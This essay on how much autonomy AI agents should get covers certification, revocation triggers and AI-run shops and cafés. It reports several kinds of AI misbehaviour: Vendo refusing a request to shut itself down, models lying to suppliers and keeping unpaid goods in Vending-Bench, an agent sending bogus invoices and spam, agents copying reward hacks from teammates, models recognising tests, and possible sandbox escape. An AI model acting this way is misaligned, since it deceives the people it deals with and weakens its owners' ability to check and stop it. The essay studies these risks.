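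A familiar setting can also change without warning. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, whose answers were delayed because so many requests came at once. The cars had handled single dark lights before, but their good record didn't cover thousands at the same time.

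The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and attackers deliberately break this assumption. An agent might fail in only 1 of 10,000 ordinary conversations, but someone who finds the wording that causes the failure can use it every time. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when they deliberately attacked the system. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but that is no reason to ignore the testers' findings. The state says separate hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled drugs. Such limits should hold even if an attacker manipulates the model.

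A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model might learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models can probably do better.

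Good behaviour in a test the model can recognise is weaker evidence than good behaviour at work, although the study didn't show that the models behaved worse outside tests. A company can reduce the problem by testing the agent on copies of real cases, inside the system it normally uses, and by continuing to check its real actions afterwards.

### Who would certify an agent?

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would expire in much the same way. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below a particular level on their scale. That body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. If the model, instructions, tools or setting changed, the developer would have to reapply, though a minor update might get a quicker review.

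Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a private company, or a non-profit such as METR, which tests AI models. A private certifier paid by developers would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to risky mortgage investments. A government agency has less reason to please developers, but it might take months to review a model that its developer will replace in three months.

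A certificate would show a water company only how an agent behaves. An agent certified at the approver level will ask for approval before it takes consequential actions, but the person answering may not catch its mistakes, and those mistakes may do harm. An AI institute could reasonably check that an agent always asks, while the water or electricity regulator decides whether asking is enough at a particular plant. The company would still need something like ExxonMobil's procedure to choose the agent's level of autonomy.

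A company can set an expiry date on an AI's permissions even without an outside certifier. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends that companies keep a table of what their security agents may do. For example, an agent might be allowed to read every mailbox but need approval to delete a message. Each row lists the person responsible for the agent, the events that would reopen the decision and the date when the permission ends. The expiry date helps only if the agent loses the permission when nobody renews it.

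### When to take autonomy away

The six cyber agencies advise companies to reduce an agent's access after failures, but someone has to decide which failures count. Utah has a clear rule for the worst ones. A company must report a severe harm to a patient, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription the AI handles, even if nobody has proved that the AI was at fault. This is sensible because a few weeks of unnecessary review does much less harm than a second injury.

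For smaller errors, a company can decide in advance how many in a month would lead it to restore approval. Suppose it accepts one error in 1,000 actions and the agent takes 100 actions a day. It should expect about three errors a month. At that rate, eight or more would occur by chance in only about 1% of months, so eight would be a reasonable trigger. Without a set number, managers who have already cut the review staff will be tempted to explain each error away.

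A trigger works slowly if people check little of the AI's work. Suppose an AI writes 100 prescriptions a week, one in 200 is wrong, and physicians review a tenth of them. On average, they will take 20 weeks to find the first error, and by then ten patients will have received a wrong prescription. Complaints from patients and pharmacists may reveal the problem sooner, but a company shouldn't count on them for errors that patients can't notice.

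Regulators also depend on companies to report honestly. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but let it continue testing with a person behind the wheel. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report about the crash with federal regulators. A company has a strong reason to hide failures when its AI's autonomy depends on its safety record, so regulators need direct access to the AI's logs.

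Lowering an agent's level also requires people who can take over the work. If Nolla's AI were writing 1,000 prescriptions a day and the company had only enough physicians to review 50, returning to full review would mean turning away 95% of patients. That may be acceptable for acne, but a water company can't turn away its customers. Before it lets an agent run the plant with fewer staff, it should ensure that enough trained operators would be available at short notice to run the plant without the agent.

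## Can a whole organisation run on AI without people?

Several companies say they aim to build, or have already built, an organisation with few or no people. None of the well-documented examples is fully autonomous. People set the goals, own the business and step in when something goes badly wrong. Most of these businesses have lost money, but the experiments show that AI agents can handle much of a small shop's office work for months.

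### What the claimants have built

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that studies AI safety by having agents run real businesses, makes the boldest claims. In *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the investor Y Combinator, the company promises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that its agents were running shops and cafés with no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He thought that AI could already replace everyone in a vending-machine company, and that it could do the same at a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in about five.

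Other claims are more modest than their names suggest. *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (Masad, 2026), by Replit's chief executive, describes a company in which people still set the direction and agents carry out the work. The start-up Skyfall AI has bought three small online businesses for its network of agents, Steve-001, to run. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. OpenAI has the narrower goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *machine organizations*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

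Albania's government has made a similar claim. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and said it would rid public tenders of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. That December, a court put the head of the agency that built it under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging. Using software that can't take bribes does little to prevent corruption if the people who control it are corrupt.

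The table asks the same questions of each of these organisations.

| | Andon Labs' shop and café | Skyfall's businesses | Diella |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the AI decide? | Stock, prices, hiring and most daily matters | Daily operations | Its part in public tenders |
| Who sets the goal? | Andon Labs | A human owner | The government |
| Who handles exceptions? | Andon Labs' staff | The owner, for the most important decisions | Officials |
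| How long has it run? | Since about spring 2026 | A few months | Since September 2025 |
| Who is liable? | Andon Labs | Skyfall | The Albanian state |

The percentage of decisions made by AI would be easy to inflate. An AI agent at a café might make 300 decisions a year about how much bread to order, while the owner makes one decision about whether to keep the café open. The agent would make 99.7% of the decisions, but the owner's one decision could matter more than all the others.

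### Project Vend

Andon Labs' businesses grew out of an experiment at Anthropic. In 2025 the two companies had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

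The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also sold metal cubes for less than they cost. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

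The second phase used newer models and better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Customers waited longer and paid more, but the offers were realistic.

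Adding an AI manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a "CEO", Seymour Cash, partly to stop it giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic says both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, both agents were ready to agree before a second employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

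Claudius also couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support" to move goods and resolve trouble with customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that *Wall Street Journal* reporters also tested the system and manipulated it into giving away its whole stock.

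### A shop, a café and three websites

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff. The shop had made sales but no profit by August, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

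The dismissal in that headline involved several people. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. On the scales used for AI agents, Luna was making a proposal for a person to approve.

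An AI agent called Mona has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026, with human baristas. It arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with suppliers. It was much worse at routine ordering. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

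The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the spending was on one-off setup costs. At first the café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day. By November it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's takings, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

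New cafés often fail under human managers too, and Andon Labs has no comparable café with a human manager. The effects on the staff are more informative. One barista told reporters that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot requests for time off and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Hanna Petersson thought Mona had set good wages, but said that Andon Labs would have stepped in if it hadn't. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection, which is a real achievement, but the credit belongs to both Mona and an employer that was ready to overrule it.

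Andon Labs deploys AI-run businesses to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. This is a good reason to run them even when they go wrong. Forgotten orders in a café do little harm, but they can reveal that an agent loses track of its own decisions.

Skyfall's self-reported financial results are better. One of its businesses increased monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. These figures don't measure profit, and three businesses are too few to distinguish good management from luck.

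Skyfall's agents have also changed how they work together. During a website update, two agents kept passing a task back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access to do it. The network then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent would settle disagreements. The fix was sensible, but it changed the network's structure. Agents can probably make such changes themselves in a small online business, but at a power company a person should decide which agent has final authority.

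### From simulated companies to real money

*TheAgentCompany*, a test from December 2024, put agents in a simulated software company with 175 tasks, such as arranging meetings and fixing code. The best agent at the time completed 24% of them. That result is out of date, since current agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI models are now tested on running whole businesses in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. By September 2026, the top model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with about $15,500 on average. The best scores had been rising by roughly $800 a month.

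Some models earned their scores partly by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had evidently made the number up on purpose. Andon Labs scored the models only on their bank balance, so the scores don't reflect the lawsuits and lost suppliers that a real company might face.

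Tests with real money have gone worse. Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app, a computer and $350 for 24 hours. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent made 1,129 tool calls, gained five users and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. Their combined revenue was zero, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Another agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a forum and sent them spam.

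The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used three of the strongest public models of late 2026. Each model started five online businesses with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules included easy refunds and a ban on sales pitches to strangers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost about $2,700.

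| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The ranking by profit favours caution. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, and an agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all 15 businesses. The 77-hour run was also too short to judge a business, since few new online shops make a profit in their first three days. The test shows that these models couldn't make money quickly under strict rules, but a longer run might have a different result.

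### How much of an AI company's work does AI lead?

AI companies have strong models, skilled engineers and a commercial reason to automate their own work, so their figures might show what is possible. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

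The 26% and 12% figures are not directly comparable because they count different things. Anthropic's covers research and development work, and Google DeepMind's covers code changes. Anthropic's test, whether AI led the work, is also looser than Google DeepMind's, whether a change was made without a person. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to make a program faster. Claude plans the work and writes ten changes, and the engineer corrects a detail in each. Claude could reasonably be said to have led that project, but all ten changes needed a person by Google DeepMind's measure.

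Anthropic's estimate relies on scores from its own models, which may rate a similar model's work too highly, and it describes work that people supervised. Neither figure covers decisions such as whom to hire, how much to spend or whether to release a model. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, and if it continued for another year, people would lead only a small part of the research. They might still keep control of the company, as a board controls a business without doing its daily work.

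### Why good agents can make a bad organisation

Running an organisation requires many steps to go right. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the formula for a run of cases without a failure applies here too. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting 100 in a row right. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right. Even then, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps, about the length of a short Vending-Bench run, without a mistake.

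The formula is too pessimistic for most businesses, because one wrong step rarely ruins everything. Mona's order of 3,000 gloves wasted money, but the café opened the next day. Organisations also catch mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and a checker fixes 90% of its errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong. The chance that 100 steps in a row end up right then rises from 37% to about 90%.

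That improvement depends on the checker noticing what the agent missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checker runs on the same model as the agent and that half of the agent's errors come from a blind spot they share. If the checker catches 10% of those errors and 90% of the others, it catches half of all errors. The chance of 100 good steps is then about 61%. Seymour Cash and Claudius had a shared blind spot of this kind with the onion contract.

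An agent may also repeat its errors. If it loses the record of ordering 120 useless eggs, it can order them again, whereas a human manager would probably remember the embarrassment. A heavy workload can also cause errors that a test of one request at a time wouldn't reveal. When about 25 *Fortune* journalists sent requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Lichtenberg quotes Lukas Petersson's admission that with a hundred parallel requests "it gets a bit overwhelmed".

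Agents can also learn *reward hacking* from each other, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Sumer Vaid's November 2026 study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

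Agents in these experiments had a chance to cheat, so 94% isn't an estimate of how often agents at a real company will do it. But anyone who plans to staff a company with agents should worry that rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and that agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks. A manager who rejects a fraudulent report may therefore be too late if other agents have already seen it. Keeping such reports out of shared records and restarting the agents that read them might help, but a company should test this before relying on it.

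Human organisations also have employees who copy each other's shortcuts and whole departments that can share a false belief. Companies therefore use outside auditors, separate the people who order goods from those who pay for them, and answer to regulators. An AI-run company could copy these arrangements by using different models for different roles and fixed software checks for payments. The auditor need not be human in principle, but it has to be independent, and at present using a person is often the easiest way to achieve that.

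### What company law requires

An organisation needs a legal form to own property, employ people and sign contracts. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human being. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person. Luna and Seymour Cash are AI systems, so neither could hold such a post.

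The rules don't require directors to make the daily decisions, so a board could let agents choose the stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers. But British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks. A director who signed whatever an agent proposed would probably breach those duties. The law guarantees that somebody can be held to account, but that person may not understand what the company is doing. A company could appoint a poorly paid director mainly to take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

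Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that an American limited liability company (LLC) might need no people at all. An LLC doesn't need a board, and state laws let its members set most of its rules in an operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps.

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to act as a particular piece of software directs.
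3. The person transfers the software and any other necessary property to the company.
4. The person leaves, and the company continues with no members.

The software would still not be a legal person, but through the company it could in effect own things and make contracts. One objection is that many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern replied that an operating agreement might be able to override that rule, and that two LLCs could own each other so that both always have a member.

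Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, rejected this reading of the law. LLC statutes assume that people or organisations stand behind a company, and a court could refuse to let a drafting gap create something the legislature never considered. Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, largely accepted that such companies were possible but thought them dangerous, because criminals could use them to hide and states that compete for company registrations would have little reason to close the gap.

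Bayern's company would also face practical obstacles. To get a US tax number, a company normally has to name an individual who controls it, and banks ask who owns their business customers. A founder could satisfy both requirements and then leave, so they make the company harder to run but not impossible. The larger problem is that people the company hurt might not be fully compensated. If it had $1,000 in the bank and no members or managers, a victim with $50,000 in medical bills might recover only $1,000. Whichever side is right about the present law, legislators could reasonably require any such company to have insurance and a human representative.

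### Does rising risk justify a ban?

The 2025 paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues, ranks AI systems by how much control people give up to them. The highest level is an agent that can write and run its own code without limits set by people beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as they give up more control. A chatbot's false statement may mislead one reader, but an agent can act on a false statement, and its later actions may build on that first one. Access to private data adds other risks. The four conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, since agents with less autonomy can provide many of the same benefits.

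In 1980, a US warning system falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People checked the report against other warning systems and realised it was a false alarm. If a machine had been authorised to retaliate by itself, the error could have started a nuclear war.

Few people would disagree about missiles. But if risk rises with autonomy, that supports only a preference for less autonomy when all else is equal. A ban on every fully autonomous agent would be justified only if the harm outweighed the benefit in all of their uses, or if it were impossible to tell the safe uses from the dangerous ones. The first condition seems false. The missile system was dangerous because it could have launched missiles. A coding agent in a sealed test environment can write and run any code overnight, and if the environment holds, the worst result is a wasted night.

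The second condition is a more serious reason for a ban. An agent that can write any program might find a way out of its sealed environment, and the better it is at programming, the less its owner can rely on software to contain it. Competition between companies is another reason. If the conditions are expensive to meet and inspectors are few, the company that ignores the conditions will have the lowest costs. A ban looks easier to enforce.

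A ban on full autonomy may not be easier in practice than setting conditions. A company could get around a ban by having someone click "approve" a thousand times a day, which would satisfy the definition without making anyone safer. Conditions can target the harm directly, for example by capping what an agent may spend, limiting whom it may contact and requiring that a person can always cut it off. When a *Fortune* employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, it refused. It may have been right to refuse, because a business shouldn't close whenever a customer asks, but its owner needs a way to shut it down that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

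The evidence therefore favours strict conditions for most uses and a ban for a few. The ban should cover agents that can widen their own permissions without limit and agents that no person can stop. It should also cover full autonomy over actions that could kill many people, except in simple protective systems that engineers can test thoroughly. ExxonMobil keeps both of its published systems well below its framework's top level, and people still set the goals for advanced telecom networks.

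### Where full autonomy makes sense

Requiring a person to check an AI's work can waste money without preventing much harm when the work is limited in scope and easy to reverse. Suppose an agent runs an office vending machine with a prepaid card that never holds more than $500. An employee who earns $24 an hour spends 15 minutes each working day checking its orders. Over 250 days the checks cost $1,500, three times what the agent could lose if it emptied the card once. The owner should drop the daily checks, refill the card by hand and review the accounts every month.

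But the card limits only the owner's losses. Bottleneck Labs gave each of its agents $300, and one of them still sent invoices for over $12,000 to strangers. A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from billing, threatening or misleading other people, or from selling them food with the wrong allergy label. The owner of the vending machine would also need to limit what the agent can do, for example by restricting it to a fixed list of suppliers and packaged products and preventing it from sending invoices. With both limits in place, there is a good case for leaving the agent alone, even if it chooses its stock badly.

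Lukas Petersson suggests another bounded use, in which a large company builds a "shadow copy" of itself. An AI would face the same decisions as the staff but have no power to carry out its choices. The company could then see where the AI and the staff disagreed and who turned out to be right. A shadow copy can't show how real suppliers would respond to the AI's offers, or whether customers would exploit it as Anthropic's employees exploited Claudius. But it could run without approval for a year at little risk, and the company would learn which parts of its work the AI handles well, before anyone's job or water supply depends on it.
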